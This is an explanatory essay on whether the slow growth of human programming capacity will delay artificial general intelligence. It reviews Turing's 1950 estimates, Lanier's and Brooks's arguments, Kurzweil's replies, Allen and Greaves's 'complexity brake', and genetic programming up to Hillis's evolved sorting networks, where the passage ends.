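# Will the limits of software engineering delay artificial general intelligence?

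## What the argument claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Definitions vary, and forecasts of its arrival vary with them. Chips were getting faster and cheaper at a steady rate, so many early forecasters calculated when a machine would match the computing power of a brain and expected AGI around that date. According to an old objection, AGI could be delayed even with enough hardware, because people have to write the software and their ability to do so improves much more slowly than chips do. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts were among those criticized, called this the "criticism from software". His summary of it, which appears in *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*, is that hardware gains are exponential while software is "stuck in the mud".

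Set out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. AGI needs a very large and intricate program.
2. People must write that program.
3. Their programming capacity (how much working software people, with their languages and tools, can produce and keep working in a given time) grows slowly.
4. Code that machines evolve or write cannot replace theirs, because nobody could read or maintain it.
5. Such code would also waste computing power.

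Therefore AGI is decades away.

A blog post, *Singularity Near?* (2014), comes close to stating all of this. It dates the popular programming languages of its day almost entirely to the 1980s and 1990s (C is even older, which strengthens the point). To show why faster chips would not help, the post imagines a publisher who hires programmers to write software that picks likely bestsellers from manuscripts. Even with unlimited speed and memory, the programmers could soon reject manuscripts full of spelling mistakes but would then hardly know where to begin, because each layer of the job rests on the one below and is far harder to write. The post also rejects two ways of automating the programming. It argues that code generators, programs that write other programs, can handle repetitive chores such as making input forms from a database, but that hard programming takes insight. It adds that genetic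 algorithms, which breed programs by random variation and selection, had produced little. The post concludes that there is little hope of adequate software within the century.

According to the argument, machines cannot write the hard parts of the code at all. This is separate from the worries that nobody could read machine-written code or that it would be wasteful. Jaron Lanier raised a related concern about waste in his essay *One Half a Manifesto* (Edge, 2000), though the bloat that annoyed him was mostly in software that people had written.

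### Writing, searching and training

A computer follows instructions held in its memory. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), which introduced the Turing test, gives an example from a time when programmers wrote these instructions directly. The instruction is to add the number in storage position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in 4302. In the machine it would look more like 6809430217, where the final 17 stands for the operation. Changing one digit could make the machine fetch a different number or perform a different operation. Turing used "programming" to mean drawing up a table of these instructions.

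Today, programmers almost always write source code instead. This is text in a programming language such as C or Java, which has a strict grammar. The addition above might read "total = total + price". A program called a compiler translates the source code into the numerical instructions that the processor runs. One line of source code can stand for many machine instructions, so a better language lets one person produce more. Critics who doubt that programmers will speed up therefore look at how old the languages are.

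A test suite is a set of automatic checks that a program must pass. Each check feeds the program an input and compares the output with the right answer. Turing's paper happens to contain something that a test would catch. In a sample dialogue the respondent adds 34957 to 70764 and, after a pause of about thirty seconds, gives 105621. The right sum is 105721. (Turing may well have planted the slip, since a machine that imitates a person should not be too good at arithmetic.)

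People can often check an answer that they do not know how to produce, and search exploits this. Turing gave the example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Someone could reason out the answer, or they could write only the check and have the machine try 51, 52, 53 and so on. It would stop on the 31st try, at 81, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. The machine could also draw numbers at random, so that it need not keep track of what it has tried, though it may then try the same number twice. Evolved code comes from this kind of procedure, with programs as the candidates. The machine makes random changes to a population of programs, runs each one against the check, keeps the best scorers and repeats. People write the check and the loop around it, but they do not design the winning program and need not know why it works.

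Training is also a search, but a guided one. A neural network is a large formula full of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets them from examples. Suppose the formula has a single weight, output = w × input, and the only example says that an input of 2 should give 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, which is 4 too low. Calculus gives the direction in which to move w and a sensible distance. Under the usual rule, with a step size of 0.1, w rises by 0.1 × 4 × 2 = 0.8, to 1.8, and the output becomes 3.6. The next step takes w to 2.28, and later steps bring it closer to 3, a value that no programmer entered. Training a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, works in much the same way but adjusts billions of weights at once.

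How people can fix a program's mistakes depends on how the program was made. In hand-written source code, a programmer can find the faulty line and change it. A trained network has no such line, and its makers find it hard to repair by looking for specific bugs. Deccan Herald's *AI's black boxes just got a little less mysterious* attributes this difficulty to the way they build it. They can instead train the network further, or on better examples. An evolved program is an awkward case because people can read its instructions, but no designer had a reason for any of them.

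### Which premises the conclusion needs

The argument needs all of its first three premises to predict a delay. If the program is small, if something other than people can write it, or if programming capacity grows fast, the argument gives no reason to expect a delay of decades. The claims about machine-written code only defend the premise that people must write the program.

If people can read and maintain code that machines write, the claim that people must write the program loses its main support, though a critic could still argue, as *Singularity Near?* does, that machines cannot manage the hard parts. The unreadability premise also depends on an unstated assumption that people cannot use code that nobody can read. This assumption has some force for a big shared project. The software developer Armin Ronacher wrote in July 2026 that large projects have never been limited only by how fast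 one person produces code, and that they depend on how well people coordinate their understanding of the system. The assumption has less force for a program that its owners can throw away and evolve or train again from scratch.

The argument could hold even if its premise about waste were false, since unreadable code that ran fast would still be unreadable. Waste also couldn't support the argument alone, because better hardware can make up for it. If hardware doubles in power every 18 months, the rate that *Singularity Near?* gives for transistor counts, then code that needs ten times the computing power it should delays its builders by 3.3 doublings, or about five years. Thousandfold waste delays them by about fifteen years, and millionfold waste by about thirty. If chips stopped improving, as the same post suggests they might, waste would matter far more, but hardware would then be as much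 of an obstacle as software.

The premise about size is the most ambiguous of the five, because "program" can mean everything in the machine's memory or only the part that people write. The two are nearly the same in hand-written software, but a trained network's weights can fill an enormous file even when the source code that trains them is short. AGI might therefore take up a huge amount of memory without requiring people to write much code.

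Then there is the word "decades". Slow growth does not deliver it unless one also knows how much there is to write. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) makes this complaint about a related argument by Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft: from the bare claims that progress is slow and the distance long, it is hard to tell whether the field will miss a particular date. A little algebra shows what is missing. If the job would take N years at today's output, and output grows at a continuous rate g, the time to finish is

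T = ln(1 + gN) / g.

If N is 1,000 years, a figure chosen only for illustration, the job takes about 152 years at 2% annual growth, 79 years at 5%, and 12 years at 50%. Halving the job at 5% growth saves only about 13 years, so for a job this big, the growth rate matters much more than the size.

Critics had reasons for estimating low growth. Braverman (2017), in *Hidden complexity in software could be a problem*, quotes an article in The Atlantic saying that programmers' methods and tools had changed remarkably little since the 1980s. Fred Brooks gave a more principled reason in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, which Luu summarises and rejects in *Against essential and accidental complexity*. Brooks argued that some of the difficulty of programming lies in the problem itself, and that better languages and tools can remove only the rest. If half of the work lies in the problem itself, even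 perfect tools can at most double a programmer's output. *Singularity Near?* at least names the evidence that would count against it, which is that most software comes from some way of working vastly more productive than typing code line by line. Even then, the post allows only that the singularity might be "a few decades away".

### Turing's estimate

In 1950 Turing had estimated both the amount of programming needed and the speed of the programmers, for a narrower goal than AGI. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. He thought adequate hardware would probably be available, and wrote that the problem was "mainly one of programming".

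Turing said he would be surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage. That was half of what he estimated the eleventh edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica to contain, and about 6,000 times the capacity of the computer at Manchester. He based his estimate of programming speed on his own work. He had moved to Manchester in 1948 to plan software for that computer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, and he produced about a thousand digits of program a day. If those were also binary digits, and if an instruction took ten decimal digits as in his own example, he wrote about thirty instructions a day.

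He gave the answer, sixty workers for fifty years, without the working. It goes like this:

- 1,000,000,000 digits ÷ 1,000 digits per worker per day = 1,000,000 worker-days
- 60 workers × 50 years × 365 days = 1,095,000 worker-days
- 1,095,000 worker-days × 1,000 digits = about 1.1 billion digits

So "steadily" has to mean nearly every day of the year. At 250 working days a year the job would need eighty people.

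Turing's estimate holds only "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket", which is a large condition. Muggleton, in *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence*, remarks that Turing must have known from his work on an early computer, the pilot ACE, how much programmers throw away while they debug. The estimate also depends heavily on the size of the store. With 10⁷ digits, which Turing thought practicable with the techniques of 1950, sixty people would finish in under six months. With 10¹⁵, the top of the range he cited for the capacity of the brain, the job would take sixty million people fifty years. The calculation also considers only writing speed and assumes that the workers know what to write, whereas the critics' first premise is that the program is intricate as well as large.

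Three thousand person-years is a big project but not an absurd one. Still, Turing wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable", and suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one that simulates an adult's. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with rather little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, and hoped that the mechanism would be small enough to program easily. He expected the education to take about as much work as a human child's.

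Nobody would find a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, the changes to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it, rather than waiting for one to arise by chance. The one-weight example above works in a similar way, but uses calculus instead of the experimenter's guess to choose each change.

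Turing also saw a possible problem with the plan. If a machine learns only from rewards and punishments, the amount of information it receives is limited by how many its teacher gives. At one signal a second, day and night, teaching it all billion digits this way would take about 32 years, and the work would only have moved from the programmers to the teacher. Turing therefore proposed that the teacher also use a language to give the machine orders and facts. Muggleton concludes that Turing favoured a machine with built-in logic and background knowledge over one that starts from blank sheets, but Turing's wording is more open. He wrote that opinions may vary about how complex the child machine should be, and he described both a simple machine and one with a complete system of logic built in.

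Turing was blunter about whether anyone would understand the grown-up machine. In ordinary computing, one aims for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. The teacher of a learning machine, by contrast, "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict how the pupil will behave. Turing did not count this as a defect. Earlier in the paper he had wanted his definition of a machine to allow for devices that work even though their builders cannot satisfactorily describe how. He thus accepted in advance what the critics treat as disqualifying in their fourth premise. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) similarly says that the company's Claude models learn their own strategies during training, and that these "arrive inscrutable to us, the model’s developers".

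## The case that people cannot program general intelligence soon

Turing hoped to shift most of the work from programmers to teachers. Fifty years later Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, looked at the software people had written since and doubted that they could ever hand the job over. In his essay for Edge, he wrote that before computers can design their own successors, someone has to write the software that starts the process, and that "humans have given absolutely no evidence of being able to write such software".

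### Software and Moore's law

Lanier accepted the usual forecast for hardware. He gave Moore's law as a doubling of speed for a given cost every year and a half or so, which comes to about a millionfold in thirty years, and he thought a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product by about then. But people don't seem able to write much better software as computers get much faster, which he called the "Great Shame" of computer science. He even saw a reverse Moore's law, with programs growing slower and more bloated until they used up whatever the hardware offered. He admitted that this wasn't entirely fair, since speech recognition and translation had improved and people were learning to run larger databases.

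The complaint dates back to at least 1968, when attendees at a NATO conference in Garmisch, Germany, coined the term "software crisis". Four years later, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra blamed the crisis on the growing power of computers. He said programming had been a mild problem when there were only a few weak computers, but had become as gigantic as the computers themselves.

Lanier gave non-technical readers the example of an indexing program, which goes through every file on a computer in advance so that later searches are quick. Indexing took about an hour on his laptop from ten years earlier. On his current laptop, which was faster and had more capacity in every respect, it had to run overnight.

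Part of Lanier's explanation was that doubling the size of a problem usually much more than doubles the time needed to solve it. Suppose that in ten years the amount of data and the speed of the processor both grow a hundredfold, which is about what a doubling every 18 months gives. If the work grows in proportion to the data, the job takes as long as before. If it grows with the square of the data, there is 10,000 times as much work, and a one-hour job takes about four days. For a one-hour job to take eight hours, the work would have to grow roughly as the data to the power 1.45. The work of indexing should grow more slowly than that, because it depends mostly on sorting, and with good methods the work of sorting grows only a little faster than the data. Lanier's other explanation fits better. Hard disks had grown faster than the speed of the interfaces to them, so a faster processor spent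 longer waiting for data.

The indexing example concerns how fast a program runs, but a forecast of delay needs evidence about how long people take to write one. For that, Lanier relied on what he called "brittleness", the tendency of a program to fail outright after a small error or change instead of getting slightly worse. In his words, "Software breaks before it bends." A program with one missing character, for example, may not run at all. People are therefore reluctant to touch old code that works, and this legacy code comes to dominate software as it grows. Programmers then have to deal with endless subtle incompatibilities between pieces of code from different sources.

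This cost can grow faster than the program because each new chunk of code might clash with every existing one. Ten chunks form 45 pairs that might clash, while a hundred form 4,950, or 110 times as many. Programmers can prevent most of these clashes by letting each chunk communicate with only a few others. Lanier doubted that they would take the trouble, because planning for the convenience of future programmers is slow and expensive, and faster chips put them under pressure to release new versions ever more quickly.

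All this led him to ask whether software is unwieldy only because of human error or because of something intrinsic to software. If the forecasts of Kurzweil and others had any credibility at all, he wrote, this was the most important question about the future of mankind. He offered only "metaphorical support" for the intrinsic answer. Germs evolve resistance to a new drug quickly but would take a very long time to evolve into owls, and he suspected that in software, too, whatever can change fast cannot change very much. That is a loose analogy, but the question matters to anyone who hopes that machines will take over the programming. Machine programmers might escape troubles that come from human impatience, but they would inherit any that are built into software. Lanier thought that many of the human failings he listed might arise even if non-human agents wrote the code. (Nor did he expect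 evolution to write it for us.)

His claim that the core techniques of software had not kept up with hardware was weaker. Edward Lazowska, a computer scientist at the University of Washington quoted in the blog post *Moore's Law*, said that better algorithms (procedures for solving a problem) had brought gains that make even Moore's law look trivial. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, says that algorithms and hardware have improved at roughly the same rate and looks for a common cause. Lazowska added that progress is harder to measure in algorithms for nonnumerical tasks. This seriously limits his point here, because most of what people do with their intelligence is nonnumerical. Better algorithms also make programs run faster without necessarily making new ones easier to write.

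### Essential and accidental difficulty

Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, called the intrinsic part of the difficulty "essential" and the rest, which better languages and tools can remove, "accidental". For example, someone writing a payroll program in the numerical code of Turing's day had to remember which storage position held the running total. This difficulty is accidental, because a language with named variables removes it. But the program must also apply every rule on tax, overtime and sick pay, and somebody has to find those rules and decide what to do where they conflict. That work is the same in any language. Brooks thought that the hard part of building software was specifying, designing and testing the concepts, and that syntax errors were "fuzz" compared with the conceptual errors in most systems.

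He traced essential difficulty to four properties of software: complexity, conformity, changeability and invisibility. Programs are complex for their size because a larger program has more different parts, whereas a larger wall mostly has more of the same bricks. They must conform to institutions and other systems that people designed without considering the programmer. Users keep wanting them changed because changing text looks much easier than changing a building. They are invisible in that nobody can draw one the way an architect draws a floor plan. An AGI written by hand would presumably be extremely complex, and it would have to deal with many human institutions.

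Brooks's distinction puts a ceiling on what tools can do. If a share e of the work is essential, and better tools make the rest k times faster, a programmer's output rises by a factor of

1 / (e + (1 − e)/k).

However large k gets, this cannot exceed 1/e. Anderson (2000), in lecture slides on the essay, explains that for a tenfold improvement, accidental difficulty would have to account for nine tenths of the effort and tools would have to reduce it to zero. Brooks didn't believe it took up that much, and thought it highly unlikely that tools could remove all of it. For a thousandfold improvement, accidental difficulty would have to take up 99.9% of the effort.

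Brooks's essay begins with managers who want software costs to fall as fast as hardware costs, and he saw no way to achieve this in the decade ahead. He predicted that no single development, in technology or management, would improve productivity, reliability or simplicity tenfold within ten years. He also said that programmers should never expect twofold gains every two years, like those in hardware. Both statements are compatible with slower growth from many small improvements.

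They also allow for reuse. Brad Cox, who scanned the essay and put it online, wrote a book and founded a company because he disagreed with its main conclusion. He hoped for a market in software components. A programmer who buys a component does not have to specify or design it, so reuse cuts essential work as well as accidental work. But somebody must have built the component already. Programmers writing payroll software can buy many of the components they need, but in 1986 nobody could sell the components of a general intelligence.

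Tratt (2013), in *General Purpose Programming Languages' Speed of Light*, explains why new languages might not help much even with accidental difficulty. He saw many small gains in programming languages over the previous twenty years and no major advance. His argument for expecting few more goes like this:

1. Every concept in a language costs its users some mental effort.
2. The more concepts a language already has, the harder people find it to take in new ones.
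3. At some number of concepts, people cannot understand any more.

Nearly all languages share a large core, which has been settling since the late 1950s and includes hard ideas such as recursion (a procedure that calls itself). This leaves little room for anything else. Tratt cites C++ as a cautionary example, a language so large that, as far as he could tell, nobody understood every aspect of it, not even its inventor.

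Tratt argues that programmers can't simply learn only the features of a programming language that they need, because they rely on libraries, which are collections of other people's code, and a library can force its users to understand the features its author chose. He expects earlier and better teaching to help somewhat, but not to make a fundamental difference. Even well-designed languages can be hard to understand. He had seen world-renowned experts baffled by the type systems of Haskell and Scala, which catch many errors before a program runs. He thinks that even with tools that help people read and check code, programmers must still understand the detail at some point.

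The argument is plausible, but it does not quite prove a limit. Tratt states his second step as an inverse proportion, which would make each new concept harder to learn but never impossible. Only the third step introduces a hard limit, and he supports it with experience rather than measurements. His comparison with the speed of light suits the milder claim that learning keeps getting harder, since an object needs ever more energy for each further gain in speed. He also allows for an unforeseen breakthrough, and he expects real gains from domain-specific languages, which serve one kind of work, such as statistics. It's hard to see how those would help with AGI, though, because someone designing a language for building minds would first have to know which concepts belong in it. The limit he describes is also on human comprehension, so it doesn't obviously apply to a programmer that isn't human.

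### Kurzweil's reply of 2001

In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", a phrase he took from a colleague. He argued that an engineer immersed in today's difficulties often fails to see where the field as a whole is heading. He then went through Lanier's complaints.

Lanier wrote that it is essentially impossible to get computers to do complex tasks reliably, without crashes or security breaches, in a way that people can later modify. In reply, Kurzweil cited the software that controls a growing share of aircraft landings and the software that monitors patients in critical care. He knew of no plane crash caused by automated landing software. These are good counterexamples to the claim that complex software must be brittle, but they are weaker evidence against Lanier's next claim, that people can approximate reliability only at great expense. Engineers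 can also specify in advance what counts as a successful landing, and nobody has a comparable specification for general intelligence.

Kurzweil responded to the point about sluggish software by inviting Lanier to try doing some real work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He argued that programs always stay at the edge of what the hardware can manage because users keep demanding more sophisticated functions, and that faster chips would quickly eliminate the delays if those demands stopped growing. This is a fair answer to the reverse Moore's law, because it explains the slowness as a result of adding functions that people wanted, but it doesn't address the worry about legacy code.

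His best-known comparison was of speech recognition software. In 1985, $5,000 bought a package that recognized 1,000 words, could not follow continuous speech, and needed three hours of training to a user's voice. In 2001, $50 bought one that recognized 100,000 words, followed continuous speech, and needed five minutes of training. Measured by words per dollar alone, the software improved ten-thousandfold in sixteen years, doubling about every 14 months, which is about as fast as hardware.

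However, the price of a copy is weak evidence of how much labour went into writing the program. A company that sells a hundred times as many copies can charge far less for each, even if its programmers work no faster. Faster chips helped too, since a program that searches 100,000 words needs a better computer than one that searches 1,000. Lanier had already named speech recognition as an exception. Kurzweil himself says that engineers in this field typically use self-organising methods such as neural networks, so the comparison may be better evidence that training works than that programming had sped up.

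### The six-year doubling

Kurzweil conceded that software development was improving more slowly than hardware. He estimated that its productivity doubles about every six years, while the price-performance of processors was doubling about every year. He based this estimate on forty years of writing software. He said his teams of three or four people now achieved in a few months what a dozen people or more had needed a year or more to do 25 years before.

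The anecdote roughly fits the estimate. Twelve people working for a year is 144 person-months, and three people working for three months is nine, a sixteenfold gain. That is four doublings in 25 years, or one every six and a quarter years. If the smaller team was four people working for four months, the doubling time would be about eight years. But this is one man's recollection of his own teams, and only he judged the objectives to be comparable.

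Kurzweil's figure is also compatible with Brooks's forecast. Doubling every six years multiplies output by about 3.2 in a decade, well short of ten. Brooks's ceiling raises a further question about how long the doubling can go on. If a tenth of the work is essential and tools alone do the speeding up, growth at this rate reaches the ceiling in twenty years and stops. It can continue for longer only if something also reduces the essential work, as reuse does. (Kurzweil credited class libraries, which are collections of reusable code, among other things.)

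A programmer whose output doubles every six years improves slowly compared with chips. Intel's 8086 processor of 1978 had 29,000 transistors, and its Core 2 Duo of 2006 had 291 million, about ten thousand times as many. Over the same 28 years, the programmer would have become 25 times as productive. A thousandfold gain would take ten doublings, or sixty years, which counting from 2001 means 2061. A growing number of programmers would bring that date forward, to the extent that they could work together efficiently. Critics who expected AGI to be decades away could therefore have cited Kurzweil's number in support.

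Kurzweil's usual defence against errors also fails if programming output grows this slowly. In an exchange published in 2000, a sceptic told him that he might be underestimating the complexity of the brain by many orders of magnitude. Kurzweil answered that it hardly mattered, because an error of a factor of a thousand meant a delay of nine years, and a factor of a million meant seventeen. These figures assume that capacity doubles in less than a year, as he expected of hardware. If output doubled every six years, underestimating the programming by a factor of a thousand would add about sixty years, and by a factor of a million about 120.

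Kurzweil's favourite example of engineer's pessimism has the same problem. He wrote that in 1985 biochemists doubted that anyone could transcribe the human genome in fifteen years, because they had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it. At that pace the job would have taken N = 10,000 years. The formula T = ln(1 + gN)/g gives about 13 years if output doubles every year, so the biochemists were too pessimistic. But if output had doubled only every six years, the rate at which Kurzweil thought programming improved, the job would have taken 61 years and the pessimists would have been right.

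Kurzweil nevertheless expected adequate hardware by 2020, when $1,000 worth of computing would be able to emulate a human brain, and the software by around 2030. By the same formula, if output doubles every six years, programmers can do about 240 years' worth of work at the 2001 pace by 2030. His date for the software is consistent with that doubling if the job takes no more work than that. He therefore needed the program to be small, and he gave a reason for thinking that it is.

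Kurzweil based this on the genome, which holds about 800 million bytes. He estimated that removing the repetition leaves only 23 million, less than Microsoft Word takes up. The brain that develops from it has some 100 trillion connections, and he estimated that describing them would take a million times more information than the genome contains. He explained the gap by saying that the genome specifies processes rather than finished wiring. The connections start out largely random and organise themselves as the person encounters the world. He thought people could likewise use self-organising methods, instead of spelling out every rule, to make a machine more complex without making it more brittle.

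At Turing's rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty people writing every day could copy out the twenty-three million bytes, or 184 million binary digits, in a little over eight years. That estimate covers only the typing, not the time needed to work out what to type. A ten-letter password is also short, but there are about 141 trillion possibilities to try. Evolution took billions of years to produce the genome. The genome also does its work inside a living cell, whose chemistry a computer would have to replace. The genome's size is good evidence that a short specification of an intelligent system can exist, in the right surroundings, but it is little evidence of how long people would take to find one.

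Kurzweil expected people to learn the methods of intelligence from the brain, rather than program intelligence link by link or find it through a huge evolutionary search. As proof that this could work, he cited Lloyd Watts, who had built software models of more than a dozen brain regions that process sound. With these models as its front end, a speech recognition system could pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil called it conservative to expect detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years.

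### Failed dreams and the complexity brake

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vernor Vinge (2007), a mathematician and novelist who did much to popularise the idea of a technological singularity, imagines that every such plan fails. In this "Age of Failed Dreams", nobody ever works out how to "do the software". Software projects that try to exploit more powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly, and some have to be abandoned. Since nobody can make proper use of better chips, demand for them falls, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law gives out even though no physical barrier stands in its way. The Singularity has still not happened by 2040.

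In Vinge's scenario, builders cannot count on better hardware to make up for poor code, because the failure of software also stalls hardware progress. He offered this as a plausible explanation for a failed Singularity and listed its symptoms so that people could recognise it, but said in the same talk that he still regarded the Singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. His earlier essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* describes a milder version in which hardware keeps improving. He wrote that devising the software would probably be a tricky process with lots of false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only once hardware was substantially more powerful than the human brain.

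Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked Kurzweil's plan more directly in *Technology Review* in October 2011. They argued that running existing software faster would not be enough. People would have to build much smarter software, which would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition that researchers had only begun to develop. In AI Impacts' outline of the argument, people could get this software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045, when Kurzweil expected the Singularity.

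Allen and Greaves called the main obstacle the "complexity brake", meaning that each advance in understanding intelligence reveals more complexity, which slows the next. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that the closer we look at the brain, the more variation we find among its neurons, and that its structure is getting harder to understand as we learn more. They also argued that science advances irregularly. They gave the example of long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a connection between neurons through repeated use, because nobody could have scheduled its discovery.

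A brake of this kind would explain how a science can make real progress without its goal getting any closer in time. Whether it delays AGI by decades depends on numbers that Allen and Greaves did not supply. Suppose, for illustration, that fifty more advances are needed, that the next one takes a year of work at the present pace, and that each later one takes 10% more work than the one before. The total is then 1,164 years of work instead of fifty. If research output doubles every six years, the job takes about 42 years, compared with about 17 without the brake. If output doubles every two years, the job takes about 17 years even with the brake.

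AI Impacts complained of this gap. It adds that people with at least as much expertise as Allen disagree with him about the pace of progress, and that to settle the matter one would want comparable measures of what brain science and AI had achieved and how fast each was moving. The criticism also applies, at least in part, to Kurzweil. He said that the resolution and speed of brain scanning were growing exponentially, but better scans do not by themselves provide an understanding of the brain.

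In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) began by complaining that Allen had paraphrased the title of Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, apparently without reading it, and had cited only an essay from 2001. Kurzweil said he had written the book specifically to answer objections such as the stagnation of software and the complexity of the brain. This criticism of Allen may well be fair, but it doesn't provide a rate of progress either.

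In a later book, Kurzweil again used the genome to answer the complexity brake. The science writer Matt Ridley found the argument persuasive and repeated it in a newspaper column. They argue that the brain's design must be relatively simple because the genome that builds it contains only about 25 million bytes of information. This counts against Allen's claim that evolution has precisely shaped every structure in the brain to do a particular thing, since so little information cannot specify trillions of connections one by one. It is weaker evidence against the complexity brake, which concerns how hard it is for people to understand the finished brain. Simple rules can have consequences that are hard to work out, as in chess, whose rules fit on a page but whose consequences players are still working out after centuries of study.

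Cannon (2011) argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can scan, model and simulate systems they do not understand, so they might copy a brain without knowing how it thinks. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this argument. According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they gave the example of a bird: a complete diagram of its anatomy is not enough to write software that simulates its flight, because the programmer also needs to know how the parts work together. That is a good objection to copying a brain from its anatomy alone, but it leaves open how much one must know about the parts. Someone who knew exactly how each neuron behaves might simulate a whole brain without a theory of thought.

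Allen and Greaves gave less attention to building an intelligence from scratch. According to AI Impacts' outline, they argued that AI research appeared far from this goal, did not appear to be improving exponentially, and was also subject to the complexity brake. The last claim assumes that building an intelligence requires roughly the same kind of understanding as copying one, but Turing had assumed the opposite about his child machine.

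## The case that evolved code is no way out

Natural evolution produced human brains without a designer, so perhaps computers could evolve a program that people cannot write. That would contradict Allen and Greaves's assumption that people must understand intelligence before they can build it. The critics try to rule this out by arguing that evolved code is unreadable and wasteful, and researchers who have tried evolving programs have found some evidence for both claims.

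### How to breed a program

The best-known method of evolving code is genetic programming, which the Stanford computer scientist John Koza first ran in October 1987. The user chooses some building blocks, such as a few arithmetic operations, and writes a fitness test that scores any program made from them. The computer starts with a population of random programs, then repeatedly scores the programs and makes new ones from them. It picks parents at random, with better odds for programs that score higher, and makes children by crossover, which replaces a random piece of one parent with a random piece of another. It also mutates some programs by replacing a random piece with a new random piece.

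Suppose the user wants a program that turns 1, 2 and 3 into 3, 5 and 7. The building blocks are x (the input), the number 1, and the operations +, − and ×. The first population might look like this:

| Program | Outputs for 1, 2, 3 | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| x + x | 2, 4, 6 | 3 |
| x + 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 6 |
| 1 + 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 9 |
| 1 − x | 0, −1, −2 | 18 |

The computer picks the top two as parents. Crossover replaces the second x in x + x with a copy of x + 1. The child, x + (x + 1), gets every answer right.

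If the run continues, a mutation might replace the 1 with 1 + (x − x). Since x − x is zero, the longer program is also perfect and just as likely to become a parent. A later mutation might turn x − x into (x − x) × (x + 1). The last bracket could now contain anything, because the program multiplies it by zero. The program has grown from five symbols to thirteen, not counting brackets, and still computes the same thing.

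The useless code even protects the program's descendants. A random change almost anywhere in x + (x + 1) breaks it, but three of the thirteen symbols in the longer version can change without affecting the output. Bloat is the growth of evolved programs without a matching gain in what they do.

According to Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control*, computer experts did not expect that programs could be bred, because they thought a randomly altered program would either run flawlessly or crash. Koza nevertheless evolved programs that could balance a broom on a moving skateboard or find a way through a maze. This worked partly because users of genetic programming choose building blocks that run in any combination. They even define division by zero, usually as 1. Lanier's remark that software breaks before it bends is true of most programming languages, but not of one designed for random changes. However,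 genetic programming usually produces formulas and small control programs in these special languages, not the kind of software that programmers write.

### Lanier on Darwinian software

Some people expected computers to become smart as they became fast. In his essay for Edge, Lanier suggested that evolution appealed to them because it explained where the creativity would come from. He thought that AI researchers had failed for decades to build abstract representations of the world in computers, and had then given up without admitting it. Many he had recently talked to hoped useful software would evolve, and didn't seem to care much how it would work.

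Lanier doubted that code would evolve very far. He wrote that evolution in nature appears to be "brilliant at optimizing, but stupid at strategizing". It produced marvellous feet, claws, fins and paws but missed the wheel, which he thought would benefit creatures in plenty of environments. (Some bacteria swim with a rotating tail, which comes close.) Evolution is like a hiker in thick fog who only steps uphill, and so stays at the top of the nearest hill even if there is a mountain across the valley. An animal with half a wheel is worse off than one with a good leg, so natural selection removes it. Lanier admitted that the explanation might instead be that human hands could make things that DNA could not, but he thought it premature to be certain of that.

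He also argued that more than a decade of work around the world on Darwinian approaches to software had produced some "fascinating and impressive isolated results" but nothing that would make software in general any better, though he said he enjoyed taking part in the research.

Ten years earlier, Danny Hillis of the supercomputer company Thinking Machines had met the same difficulty and found a partial remedy. *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) describes his attempt to evolve sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers in two positions if they are in the wrong order. To sort three numbers, for example, one can compare the first and second positions, then the second and third, then the first and second again. The aim is to use as few comparisons as possible. For sixteen numbers,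 human designers had got down to 65 in 1962, 63 in 1964, and 62 and then 60 in 1969. Some had believed that 65 was the minimum, and later that 63 was.

Hillis bred populations of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations and scored each network by the share of test inputs it sorted correctly. Most of the best human designs begin with the same 32 comparisons, about half of their total, so he started every network with those. His best evolved network needed 65 comparisons, no better than the human record of 1962. The population tended to settle early on a few decent designs, which could hardly improve without first getting worse.

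He then made the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test inputs, and it scored a point for every input that its network failed to sort. Whenever a flawed design became common, the parasites evolved towards inputs that exposed its flaw, so the population of networks could not settle on it for long. The best network from these runs needed 61 comparisons. That was better than every human design except the record holder, a 60-comparison network that the mathematician Green had found by hand.

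That is impressive optimising, and it shows that a better setup can help a population escape a local optimum. But Hillis devised the strategy, supplying the first steps and the idea of using parasites.

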